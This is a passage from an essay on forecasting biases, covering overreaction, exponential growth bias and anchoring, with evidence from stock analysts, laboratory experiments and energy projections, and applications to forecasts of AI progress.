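The fraction $K$ is close to 1 if one-off items are small, and lower if they are large, because then much of the surprise will not last. An analyst with diagnostic expectations moves further:

$$\hat f^{\,\theta}_t = a\hat f_{t-1} + K(1+\theta)\,s_t$$

Bordalo and colleagues chose the parameters that best matched how company earnings fluctuate and how strongly analysts overreact. They estimated $K$ at about 0.76 and $\theta$ at 0.90, so analysts reacted to news nearly twice as strongly as it warranted.

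Suppose an analyst expected earning power of 0.10, on a logarithmic scale, and the latest results imply 0.30, a surprise of 0.20. A rational analyst raises the estimate to 0.10 + 0.76 × 0.20, or about 0.25. An analyst with diagnostic expectations raises it to 0.10 + 1.44 × 0.20, or about 0.39, which is higher than the 0.30 the results implied. If the next quarter brings no surprise, the second analyst has nothing new to exaggerate and cuts the estimate to 0.24, even though there was no bad news.

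In this simple version, the excess disappears after one quarter. The model fit the data better when it had analysts comparing the present with the situation about eleven quarters earlier, which makes the excess last nearly three years.

Bordalo and colleagues did not use share returns to choose the parameters, which makes returns a useful check. When they simulated 4,000 companies over 35 years, the bottom tenth returned 8.6 points a year more than the top tenth, compared with 12 in the real data. The model matched analysts' forecasts less well. Its simulated growth forecast for the top tenth was 22.5%, far below analysts' actual forecast of 39%. The theory also implies that forecasts for the bottom tenth should be too low, but they were slightly too high. An upward bias in all forecasts would help explain both failures, and other researchers usually attribute that bias to analysts' incentives.

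### The kernel of truth

In this theory, analysts exaggerate real patterns, which Bordalo and colleagues call the "kernel of truth". Exceptional companies, which they nickname "Googles", were indeed more common in the top tenth. The top tenth stood out most from other companies at growth rates above 40% a year, but analysts vastly overestimated how many companies in that group would grow that fast.

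Analysts cut their growth forecasts for the top tenth of companies by an average of 2.6 points between one year's results and the next, including for companies whose results had beaten expectations. They raised forecasts for the bottom tenth by 0.6 points, including for companies whose results had disappointed. These revisions don't fit a simpler account called adaptive expectations, in which analysts adjust their forecasts by the same fraction of each surprise for every kind of company, because they would then cut a forecast only after bad news. The revisions are consistent with analysts knowing that growth tends to return to normal but not allowing for it enough.

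Diagnostic expectations also imply that analysts overreact more when earnings are a better signal of the future. Bordalo and colleagues therefore grouped companies by how persistent earnings growth was among firms of similar age in the same industry. The return gap between the bottom and top tenths was 7.2 points in the group with the least persistent growth and 11.5 points in the group with the most persistent growth.

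### Other explanations

Analysts might publish high forecasts to please companies or investors without believing them. Bordalo and colleagues answer that if analysts copy investors' enthusiasm, the forecasts still reveal what investors believe. They also found that shares in the top tenth did well around earnings announcements in the years before the ranking but poorly around them afterwards, especially in the first year. Investors were apparently disappointed too, which would be odd if they had seen through the forecasts. This is good evidence that investors shared the error, but analysts may still have exaggerated on purpose.

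Risk, the usual alternative explanation for differences in returns, does not appear to explain the lower returns on shares in the top tenth. Investors would accept lower returns on safer shares, but these shares moved more with the market than others did. Their beta, the usual measure of that sensitivity, was 1.51, against 0.79 for the bottom tenth, and they did worse when the market fell.

The *Internet Appendix for "Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns"* also reports more elaborate adjustments, which weaken the result. The return gap is no longer statistically significant after controlling for companies' profitability and investment, or for the tendency of low-beta shares to do well. Bordalo and colleagues respond that these controls do not necessarily measure risk, and that companies in the bottom tenth naturally have low betas and good profitability. Giving larger companies more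 weight also shrinks the gap from 13.6 to 6.4 points and makes it statistically insignificant. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this to a handful of very large companies whose shares did well, mostly in the early 2000s.

These objections matter more to an investor than to someone studying forecasts. A difference in risk could explain why shares in the top tenth earned less, but not why the companies' earnings grew 11% a year when analysts had forecast 39%.

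A third alternative is that analysts and investors learned rationally but had incomplete information. For example, they might infer a company's prospects from its share price without knowing what return other investors require. A price rise could then mean better prospects or a lower required return, so forecasts of earnings growth and share returns should be negatively correlated. Their correlation was positive, at 0.23.

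Rational analysts could also have made repeated errors while they were still learning how quickly earnings growth fades. But they had decades of data to learn from, and La Porta published the warning in 1996. The return gap was still about 12 points for groups ranked from 1998 to 2015, compared with 14 for those ranked from 1981 to 1997.

Random error could also account for part of the result. If every forecast contained some random error, the highest forecasts would tend to be those with the largest upward errors, so the top tenth would disappoint even if analysts had no bias. Raised forecasts would also look like overreactions, because an accidental increase would be treated as a response to news and the outcome would tend to fall short of the raised forecast. Averaging across analysts removes some of this error, and random errors by analysts would not easily explain why investors were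 disappointed too. Still, overreaction is hard to measure in data from real companies because nobody knows the correct forecast.

### Overreaction in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid this problem by generating the data themselves. In a large forecasting experiment, *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) asked people to predict the next values of a computer-generated series. The working-paper version, *Overreaction and Working Memory* (2020), describes the design. Each participant saw 40 past values, then made forecasts for another 40 rounds, with a new value appearing each round. Participants were randomly assigned a series with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. At 0, each value is independent of the last, while at 1 the series is a random walk, so every change is permanent.

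Afrouzi and colleagues used the forecasts to calculate the persistence that participants implicitly assumed. It was close to 1 for the random walk, which is correct, but about 0.4 for the independent values, where the correct figure was 0. Participants overreacted to the latest value most when it was least useful for predicting later ones. They also overreacted more when forecasting further ahead. MIT students who understood this kind of series made the same error, so unfamiliarity with the statistics does not explain it.

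Diagnostic expectations cannot explain overreaction at zero persistence. When values are independent, the latest one does not change the correct forecast, so there is no real change to exaggerate and the theory predicts no overreaction. Afrouzi and colleagues instead propose a mechanism based on memory. People need to estimate the long-run average of the series, but recalling old values takes effort, so they rely too much on the latest one. Forecasts for the distant future depend more on the long-run average, which would explain why overreaction grows with the horizon.

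Bordalo and colleagues found larger return gaps among companies whose earnings growth was more persistent, while Afrouzi and colleagues found less overreaction when the series was more persistent. These results seem to conflict, possibly because the studies measured different things. A small mistake about lasting growth changes a share's value far more than the same mistake about temporary growth, so a return gap can be large even when the forecast error is modest. The laboratory experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues measured forecast errors more directly.

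The laboratory result implies a large error in forecasts of a company's earnings. In the earlier example, a company has grown 40% a year when the average is 10%. An analyst who assumes a persistence of 0.4 expects it to grow 22% a year. At that rate its earnings grow 2.7-fold over five years, compared with 1.6-fold if growth does not persist at all.

The same habit does little harm when a technology grows at a steady rate, because the latest rate is a good forecast of the next. This is an inference from how people forecast a fluctuating level, since none of the laboratory series compounded. It also applies only if forecasters know the current growth rate. When they estimate it from a few noisy measurements, they can still give the latest one too much weight.

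### Striking new AI models

AI forecasters often face this situation when a very capable model is released. The release raises the probability of dramatic outcomes, such as AI taking over most AI research within a few years, and so makes those outcomes representative. If the release should move a forecaster's probability of such an outcome from 10% to 20%, a forecaster with a $\theta$ of 0.9 would move to about 34%. Likewise, after a disappointing release, the most representative outcome is that progress has stalled, and forecasters would give that too much weight.

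The evidence that AI forecasters do this is indirect, because it comes from forecasts of economic and financial variables. Diagnostic expectations also appear outside stock analysis. Bordalo and colleagues cite estimates of $\theta$ of 0.91 for forecasts of credit spreads and about 0.6 on average for forecasts of macroeconomic variables. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues found in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (2022) that good news made investors too optimistic about long-term earnings growth for the US market as a whole, and especially for a subset of companies.

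In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra raised a forecast of the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100, which may be an example of this error. METR's estimate for the model that prompted the change was very uncertain, so a good part of the surprise could have been measurement error. If the newest models' horizon is still about 40 hours at the end of the year, Cotra was right to raise the forecast but raised it too far. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, though, and one person's revision cannot establish a pattern.

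A proper test would repeat what Bordalo and colleagues did with analysts. It would collect many forecasts of the same quantity, record how much each forecaster changed their forecast after a major release, and check whether those who raised theirs the most ended up too high. Sites such as Metaculus, where people update their predictions over time, could supply the data.

Forecasts of AI have often been too low, even though news about AI has mostly been good and overreacting to it should have made them too high. This suggests that some other error has been larger so far. A forecaster can overreact to every new model and still predict too little progress if they expect too little growth between releases.

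## Underestimating exponential growth

Forecasters may expect too little growth because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to judge compounding growth as more linear than it is. A low forecast alone does not show this bias, because the forecaster may not know the growth rate or may have good reasons to expect a slowdown. Experimenters rule out both possibilities by showing people the growth and telling them to assume that it continues.

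### Extrapolating a series by eye

In an early experiment published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extrapolate an exponentially growing series by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

A follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), gives the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. It grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, every year, so it will reach 22,026 in 1980. In their model, people shown a series with a yearly growth factor of $e^b$ extrapolate it with a factor of $\alpha e^{\beta b}$, where $\alpha$ is usually close to 1. In the 1975 experiment, $\beta$ was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. With $\alpha$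 at 1, these values imply a 1980 forecast of about 400 from the numbers and about 180 from a graph. Both are below 613, the result of adding the last yearly increase of 93 five more times.

Longer series do not improve forecasts, according to another follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. People do better when the series is inverted, so that population growth, for instance, appears as a shrinking area of land per person. Timmers and Wagenaar asked 35 students in Utrecht to extrapolate 21 falling series, allowing 30 seconds for each and no formal mathematics. About a quarter of those who predicted the 1980 value were roughly right. When a series fell by 39% a year, the median forecast five years ahead was about twice the correct value. For the corresponding rising series, a $\beta$ of 0.20 gives a forecast about seven times too low. Most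 of a falling series' drop has already happened in the part people see, and the series cannot go below zero.

The exact figures from the 1975 study deserve some caution. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called it "seriously flawed" and complained that researchers had kept citing it for decades. But another experiment, quoted in an Econlib (2009) blog post, found an error in the same direction. About 90% of participants underestimated the 238.64% increase produced by 25 years of 5% annual growth. Experts also underestimated it, but by less.

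### Borrowers and savers

Economists took up the subject because interest compounds. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used US household surveys from 1977 and 1983 in which people estimated the interest rate on a loan, given the amount borrowed and the monthly repayments. About 98% of them underestimated it.

Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and pays back $100 a month for a year. The interest comes to $200, which looks like 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35% because the borrower returns part of the $1,000 every month and so has the use of only about half of it on average.

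Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, but other things may explain the link. *Exponential Growth Bias and Financial Literacy*, a study of Swedish adults, found that people with the bias also scored lower on general financial knowledge, which could affect borrowing in other ways. The loan question also requires several steps of arithmetic, so people can get it wrong without neglecting compounding.

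Levy and Tasoff ran a more direct test in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016). They asked 569 US adults ten questions each in an online survey. In one, participants had to give the value after 20 periods of a $100 asset that grows by 10% in every period. The question included the growth rate, so nobody had to guess it. Participants had a week to answer, could use a calculator or ask a friend, and earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer.

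They measured each person's accuracy with a single number, $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the earlier formula. A person with accuracy $\alpha$ believes that $1 growing at a rate $i$ will be worth

$$(1+\alpha i)^T + (1-\alpha)\,iT$$

after $T$ periods. The first term compounds, but only at the reduced rate $\alpha i$. The second adds the rest of the interest in equal amounts. When $\alpha$ is 1 the answer is correct, and when it is 0 the person ignores compounding altogether.

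| Periods at 10% | Correct value of $100 | Accuracy of 0.6 | Accuracy of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110 | $110 | $110 |
| 5 | $161 | $154 | $150 |
| 10 | $259 | $219 | $200 |
| 20 | $673 | $401 | $300 |
| 40 | $4,526 | $1,189 | $500 |

The median accuracy was 0.6. About a third of participants had an accuracy of 0, and 96% scored below 1. Three-quarters were exactly right about a single period, when interest has not yet compounded, so they understood the growth rate but made mistakes when applying it repeatedly. Over long horizons, an accuracy of 0.6 has the same effect as using a growth rate of 6% when the true rate is 10%.

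Neither age nor education predicted accuracy. After the main questions, Levy and Tasoff showed 185 of the participants an adjustable graph of how $100 would grow, but these people did no better than the rest on further questions. The graph may have added little for people who could already use a calculator, or most of them may not have thought they needed help.

### Rates and doubling times

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, described the same growth to some people as a rate and to others as a doubling time. Those given the doubling time underestimated the growth much less.

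An epidemic that grows by 26% a day doubles every three days, so over 30 days it doubles ten times and grows about 1,024-fold. Many people can multiply 2 by itself ten times in their heads, but hardly anyone can work out $1.26^{30}$. A person who ignores compounding will add 26% thirty times and expect the epidemic to grow about ninefold.

The effect can also benefit lenders. Levy and Tasoff cite a British payday lender that advertised its loans as costing 1% a day. A debt growing at that rate is nearly 38 times as large after a year, though the daily figure sounds modest.

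A logarithmic scale also helps. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extrapolate scatterplots. Participants extrapolated straight-line trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones. The error was smaller when the vertical axis was logarithmic, when the data contained no noise, and among people who knew more mathematics.

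METR reports AI progress as a doubling time and usually plots it on a logarithmic scale. Both help people who forecast from its charts account for compounding, so their remaining errors are more likely to come from the doubling time they choose. For example, Ajeya Cotra's low forecast for the end of 2026 allowed for compounding but not for a shorter doubling time.

### The International Energy Agency and solar power

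Energy agencies have made similar errors, even though they do not extrapolate by eye. In a peer-reviewed study, which they also summarized in pv magazine, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University reviewed every *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's flagship report, from 1993 to 2022. The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those of solar power were far too low throughout.

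Exponential growth bias would produce this combination, because the error from ignoring compounding increases with the growth rate. World energy demand has grown about 1.4% a year over the past decade. At that rate, linear and compound forecasts differ by only 3% after 20 years. At 27% a year, roughly the rate at which solar capacity grew in 2025, they differ by a factor of nearly 19.

The resemblance does not prove the cause is the same. The IEA uses a detailed model of the energy system, and its staff understand compounding. A model can still project a nearly straight line for total solar capacity if it assumes the world will install about the same amount every year.

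The IEA has long defended its solar projections by saying that its scenarios are not forecasts. Each scenario works out what would follow from a stated set of policies, and governments have often later adopted stronger ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a single scenario as a prediction. It is a weaker defence of three decades of projections, because governments kept adding support for solar power during that time, and scenarios that leave out something that regularly happens will be biased. Measuring how much of the error came from policy would require rerunning the old models with the policies that governments later adopted.

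The reply also does not cover the agency's most ambitious scenario, which starts from net-zero emissions in 2050 and works backwards to the steps needed to get there. In the 2022 version, solar installations peak at 657 gigawatts (GW) a year in 2040. The world installed 593 GW in 2024, almost reaching that peak 16 years early, even though the scenario was meant to describe a rapid transition. Lopez and colleagues favour an entirely renewable energy system, with about four times as much solar in 2050 as the IEA's scenario. A net-zero plan can reasonably rely on other sources, so that difference does not by itself show that the IEA underestimated solar.

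### A forecast from 2025

The IEA's yearly report on renewables includes projections that the agency calls forecasts. The IEA's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* summarizes the 2025 edition, which forecasts 4,600 GW of new renewable capacity by 2030. Almost 80% of that, or a little under 3,700 GW, is solar.

According to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026), the world added more than 600 GW of solar in 2025, bringing the total to about 2,800 GW, or 2.8 terawatts (TW). The IEA puts the increase in yearly additions at about 12%. Other counts of 2024 additions are higher, which would make the increase smaller. The table projects forward from these totals under three simple assumptions.

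| Assumption for 2026 to 2030 | Solar capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|
| The world adds 600 GW every year | 5.8 TW |
| Yearly additions grow by 12% a year | 7.1 TW |
| Total capacity grows by 27% a year, as in 2025 | 9.3 TW |

The IEA's forecast implies about 5.9 TW if its period begins with 2025, and about 6.5 TW if it begins with 2026. Both figures are closer to the straight-line projection than to continued compounding.

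This time the agency gave specific reasons for caution. It cut its forecast for renewables by 5% from the year before. It cut its forecast for the United States by almost half after the government withdrew tax credits and restricted building on federal land. China, which installed more than half of the world's new solar in 2025, replaced fixed prices for solar electricity with auctions, and developers rushed to finish projects before the change and then slowed down. These reasons to expect slower growth may turn out to be right, and they don't suggest that the agency failed to understand compounding.

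The IEA's record is still a reason to be sceptical of forecasts of a slowdown, because there have been good reasons to expect one before. In 2021 the price of polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, shot up, and the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir warned in Quartz that there "could be floors these prices smash into on their way down". By 2025, according to the IEA, solar prices in China had fallen more than 60% from their 2023 level. Some of the fall was due to a glut, and the largest manufacturers were losing about 10% on their sales. Raising prices enough to cover those losses would undo only a small part of the fall.

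### Experts against trend lines

Solar capacity depends heavily on policy, and the cost of a technology depends on it somewhat less. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared earlier expert forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They did the same with hindcasts they made from several past years using Wright's law and Moore's law.

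The trend formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' middle estimates were closer to it. The experts' ranges for 2030 are generally narrower than the formulas' ranges. However, all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

Neglect of compounding cannot explain this result, because both formulas already include compounding. Moreover, extending a falling cost in a straight line makes the forecast too low. If a cost falls 10% a year, 35% of it remains after ten years, but a straight-line forecast reaches zero. Levy and Tasoff's participants made this error when they underestimated the future value of shrinking assets. The energy experts made the opposite error and forecast costs that were too high.

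Experts may have expected the decline in costs to slow, or been reluctant to say how far it could go. Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar had managed it. Meng and colleagues suggest that the formulas underestimated the decline because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, so costs fell faster than in the earlier data.

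If so, the formulas' errors are weak evidence about technologies in general. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the four researchers, said in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the analysis covered one period and technologies whose costs tend to move together. If the same policies pushed down several of the costs, the six technologies provide far fewer than six independent tests. Farmer and Lafond found no such underestimate across 53 technologies from many industries. The experts' poor results are harder to explain by an unusual period, since the formulas' forecasts for the same period were more accurate.

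The evidence that experts underestimate exponential growth would also look different if it included technologies that disappointed. Forecasters expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, for example, but those cases are usually left out.

### Forty predicted breakthroughs

Solar power is a famous case because it grew, and choosing cases by how they turned out can make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose a forecaster expects sales of each of 40 new technologies to grow tenfold. Four grow a hundredfold and the other 36 do not grow at all. If each starts with sales of 1, the forecasts total 400 and the outcomes total 436, so the forecaster was about right on average. A historian who studies only the four successes will conclude that the forecasts were ten times too low.

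To avoid this, a researcher has to start from a list drawn up in advance. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, used the "breakthrough technologies" that *MIT Technology Review* picked in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. Each year, the magazine's editors consulted leading experts and chose ten technologies they thought would soon have a profound effect on the economy. Funk looked up the sales of each, mostly for 2015.

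| Yearly sales | Number of predictions |
|---|---|
| More than $100 billion | 1 |
| $10 billion to $50 billion | 3 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 8 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7 |
| Less than $100 million | 14 |
| Too vague to measure | 7 |

The four that passed $10 billion were data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Funk interpreted doubtful cases generously, for instance by counting all of "big data" as data mining. The 14 smallest included nano solar cells, chosen in 2003. Ordinary solar modules, which were already getting steadily cheaper, supplied the solar boom.

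Sales are a rough measure of importance, and the result depends on when they are counted. Funk put sales of natural language processing, which the magazine chose in 2001, at between $1 billion and $5 billion. Chatbots have since made it a much larger business. A prediction can be right about a technology but wrong by 15 years about its timing, though the magazine had said "soon".

Funk also listed eight technologies the magazine had missed that passed $10 billion by 2015, including smartphones, cloud computing and social networking. This part of the study has the hindsight problem, because Funk found the eight by looking for successes in the business press. The list can show that the editors overlooked important technologies, but not how many equally plausible candidates they were right to leave out.

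Funk's explanation for both lists is that the editors and their academic advisers looked for scientific advances, whereas nearly all the successes depended on computer chips, memory and Internet connections that had been improving quickly for decades. Smartphones, for example, became practical once flash memory was cheap enough. Similarly, a 2002 review of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 forecasts for the year 2000 found that more than 40% had come true, with the highest success rate where the underlying technology was improving fast.

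### Technologies with and without a trend

Exponential growth bias applies to technologies that already have a record of growth. Solar modules had decades of recorded costs and growing production, so forecasters could measure the growth rate, and forecasts that ignored it were too low. In 2003, nobody could measure a growth rate for nano solar cells. Raising the forecast for such a technology to correct for exponential growth bias will usually make it less accurate, since about nine in ten of the magazine's choices fell short of $10 billion. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) notes that uncertainty about how fast a technology will spread is also greatest in its early phase, when data are scarce.

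Smartphones in 2001 were an intermediate case. They had no sales trend, but their parts had price trends, so a forecaster could have worked out roughly when those parts would become cheap enough. If a product needs $500 worth of memory and will sell only when that memory costs $50, and memory per dollar improves by 35% a year, the product becomes practical in about eight years. This calculation gives a date before which the product is unlikely to succeed, but the forecaster still has to judge whether people will want it.

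The same distinction applies within AI. METR's time horizons have a measured trend, so the record of solar power is relevant to them. A prediction that AI will transform a particular industry within five years usually has no measured trend behind it, and the record of the 40 breakthroughs is a better guide to how often such predictions come true.

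## Anchoring on old figures and revising too slowly

Even forecasters who measure a trend and compound it correctly must choose a starting figure and decide how much to revise their forecast when new figures arrive. Anchoring means keeping an estimate too close to a figure already in mind, such as last year's value. Underreaction means revising a forecast less than new information warrants.

Anchoring and slow revision often go together, since a forecaster who clings to an old forecast also gives the news too little weight. But an anchor doesn't have to be a forecast, or even relevant. *The Role of Anchoring Bias in the Equity Market* (Cen, Hilary and Wei, 2010) describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who saw the wheel stop at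 10 typically answered 25%, and those who saw 65 typically answered 45%. The participants had received no news, so underreaction to news can't explain the result.

Anchoring can also cause overreaction. Suppose a shop usually sells 100 umbrellas a month but sold 160 in a very wet month. If the owner anchors on 160 and lowers the forecast only to 130, the forecast is too high because the owner has overreacted to the latest figure. If sales had instead risen to 160 permanently, an owner who anchored on 100 and raised the forecast only to 130 would have underreacted.

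Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the typical answer was 512. Other people saw the same numbers in descending order and typically answered 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there, which may be one reason people underestimate compounding growth.

### Last month's figure

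Two economists at the US Federal Reserve tested professional forecasters for this error. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2009, studied consensus forecasts of ten monthly US economic series, including retail sales, consumer confidence and inflation, from the early 1990s to 2006. They supposed that forecasters publish a mixture of the best available forecast, $E$, and a recent value of the series, $A$:

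$$F = \lambda E + (1-\lambda)A$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, there is no anchoring. Nobody can observe $E$, but rearranging the equation gives a test:

$$E - F = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,(F - A)$$

The outcome differs from the best forecast, $E$, only by news that nobody could have predicted. So if forecasters anchor, forecasts above last month's figure will on average be too low, and forecasts below it will be too high. Suppose a confidence index stood at 100 last month and the best forecast for this month is 110. Forecasters who put 40% of the weight on the old figure will forecast 106. That is 6 points above the anchor and on average 4 points too low, so the average error is about 0.67 times the forecast's distance from the anchor.

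Campbell and Sharpe found a significant bias of this kind in eight of the ten series. For consumer confidence, the ratio was 0.71, which means forecasters put about 40% of the weight on last month's figure. For retail sales, the weight was about 20%, and the gap between forecast and anchor explained a quarter of the variation in forecast errors. The errors averaged close to zero, so a simple check for optimism or pessimism would have missed the bias. Leaving out months that followed an unusually large jump did not weaken the results much, and the estimated anchoring grew for most series.

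Anchoring on a past figure can cause overreaction as well as underreaction. Retail sales fell 2.4%, rose 7.1% and fell 3.7% in three successive months in late 2001, after the September 11 attacks. If the best forecast after the 7.1% rise was no change, forecasters who gave that rise a 20% weight and the best forecast 80% would have predicted growth of 1.4%, overreacting to the latest month.

Bond traders had evidently learned to correct for the anchoring bias in the forecasts. Campbell and Sharpe compared US Treasury yields five minutes before each data release with yields ten minutes after it. Yields responded strongly to the unpredictable part of the forecast error and hardly at all to the part that anchoring made predictable. Forecasters could presumably have learned to correct for the bias too, but Campbell and Sharpe acknowledged that an anchored forecast might best serve the forecaster's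 own interests.

### The industry norm

Cen and colleagues looked for a different anchor, the earnings per share of other companies in the same industry. Earnings per share depend on how many shares a company happens to have issued, so the dollar figure is partly arbitrary. They described two companies, identical except for their share counts, to six analysts at leading investment banks. One earned $0.10 a share on 100,000 shares and the other earned $10 a share on 1,000 shares, so both made a profit of $10,000. The industry median was about $1.50 a share. Five of the six thought the $0.10 company was more likely to double its earnings and the $10 company was more likely to see them halve.

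Six interviews are weak evidence, but US data from 1983 to 2005 fit the same pattern. Analysts' forecasts were too optimistic for companies with forecast earnings per share below the industry median and too pessimistic for those above it. Investors seem to have shared the error, unlike the bond traders. Buying shares in companies above the median and betting against those below it earned 0.76% a month after adjusting for risk. Analysts and investors also anchored on each company's own latest earnings, but trading on that anchor earned only a third as much.

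Companies with low earnings per share may differ from others in ways that make analysts optimistic without any anchoring. Stock splits help to test this, because a company that gives investors two shares for each old one halves its earnings per share without changing its business. After a split, analysts' forecasts became more optimistic compared with those for companies that had not split, especially when earnings per share were already below the industry median. Managers choose when to split, so this is not a clean experiment, but the result is hard to explain if analysts look only at the business.

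The industry norm may also explain some of the extreme growth forecasts in the study of US companies by Bordalo and colleagues. The tenth of companies with the highest growth forecasts earned only about $0.16 a share on average, while the median forecast in the data of Cen and colleagues stayed between $1.50 and $2. An analyst who expects such a company to approach the norm will forecast very fast growth.

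### Last year's earnings

The classic evidence that analysts underreact comes from Abarbanell and Bernard (1992). They wanted to explain why share prices keep drifting up after a company reports surprisingly good earnings, and down after surprisingly bad ones, when an efficient market would adjust at once. If analysts were slow to take in the news, investors who relied on them might be slow too.

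Abarbanell and Bernard regressed analysts' forecast errors on the previous year's change in earnings, according to *Analyst underreaction to past information about earnings* (Constantinou, Forbes and Skerratt, 2000). They used forecasts for 178 companies from 1976 to 1986 by Value Line, an investment research firm. Early in the year the slope was 0.08, so for every extra dollar a company's earnings had risen the previous year, its results came in 8 cents further above the forecast. Later in the year the slope fell to 0.03. Analysts underreacted, but Abarbanell and Bernard calculated that they did so at most about half as strongly as would be needed to explain the drift in share prices. They also rejected the idea that the extreme forecasts De Bondt and Thaler had found were overreactions to earnings.

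Later researchers disputed what the slope meant. Easterwood and Nutt found in 1999 that analysts underreacted to large falls in earnings but overreacted to large rises, which looks more like optimism than slowness. Constantinou and colleagues made the more basic objection that a positive slope indicates underreaction only if earnings tend to keep moving in the same direction. If a rise tends to be followed by a fall, an analyst who underreacts to last year's rise will forecast too high, and the slope will be negative.

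They therefore separated British companies whose earnings had continued in the same direction from those whose earnings had reversed, and found underreaction about six times as large as Abarbanell and Bernard had. But their sorting relied on results analysts could not yet have seen. Companies whose earnings rose again will have beaten expectations more often than not, so even unbiased forecasts for them would look too low. The larger estimate is therefore much less reliable than the smaller one. Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003) added that a minority of unusual forecast errors, including some very large negative ones, helps explain why studies reach different conclusions.

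### The revision test

Researchers can avoid guessing what the news implied by looking at how far forecasters moved. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare each forecast error with the latest revision of the forecast:

$$\text{outcome} - F_{\text{new}} = a + b\,(F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}}) + \text{noise}$$

Both forecasts are for the same outcome, made at different dates. If forecasters use the news correctly, the revision does not predict the remaining error, and $b$ is zero. If $b$ is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so forecasters revised too little. A negative $b$ means they revised too much. Bordalo and colleagues applied this test to long-term growth forecasts and found a slope of about −0.3.

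Here is a small example with forecasts of earnings growth, in percent. Analysts began by forecasting 10% for each of four companies.

| Company | New forecast | Outcome | Revision | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 17 | +4 | +3 |
| B | 12 | 12 | +2 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| D | 6 | 5 | −4 | −1 |

The errors average zero. The products of each revision and its error sum to 12 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 20, and the squared revisions sum to 40, so the slope is 20/40 = 0.5. Adding half of each revision corrects the forecasts to 16, 13, 7 and 4 and reduces the mean squared error from 3.5 to 1. If the slope were −0.3, the correction would instead subtract 30% of each revision, so an analyst who had raised a forecast from 10% to 20% should have raised it only to 17%.

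The algebra is the same as in the anchoring test, with the old forecast in place of last month's figure. If forecasters put weight $w$ on their old forecast and the rest on the best available one, the slope is $w/(1-w)$. A slope of 0.5 means they kept a third of the weight on the old forecast.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread evidence of slow adjustment in surveys of professional forecasters in the United States and elsewhere. They attribute it to information rigidity, meaning that people do not receive or absorb all the news at once. Random mistakes lower the slope, so a positive slope may understate how slowly forecasters adjust. The same problem affects the result for long-term growth forecasts.

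The result can also depend on whether the test uses individual or average forecasts. In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues found that individual forecasters typically overreacted to their own news, while the consensus underreacted. For example, ten forecasters might all start at 0 when news arrives that justifies a forecast of 10. If five move to 12 and the other five have not noticed the news yet, each of the first five has gone 2 too far, but the average is only 6, which is 4 too low. A crowd's median can therefore lag behind events even if nearly everyone who reacts to them overreacts.

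### Too slow for next quarter, too fast for the next five years

Analysts seem to revise their short-run expectations too slowly but extrapolate too much from past growth when they forecast long-term growth, according to earlier research that Guo, Li and Wei summarize in *Security Analysts and Capital Market Anomalies*.

One possible explanation is that forecasters do not vary the persistence they assume as much as they should. Suppose a company's earnings come in 10 points above expectations, and 9 of those points will remain next quarter but only 1 after five years. An analyst who assumes that half of any surprise lasts will expect 5 points to remain in both cases, which is too few for next quarter and too many after five years. Laboratory experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues support only part of this account. Their participants assumed too much persistence when there was little, but were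 about right when every change was permanent.

*A model of investor sentiment* (Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, 1998) explains the two errors by the pattern of news instead of the forecast horizon. In the model, changes in earnings are unpredictable, but investors believe that companies alternate between phases in which changes reverse and phases in which they continue. After one good result, investors expect some of it to reverse, so they underreact. After several good results in a row, they conclude that the company is in a growth phase and overreact. This fits the companies with the highest growth forecasts, most of which had several good years behind them.

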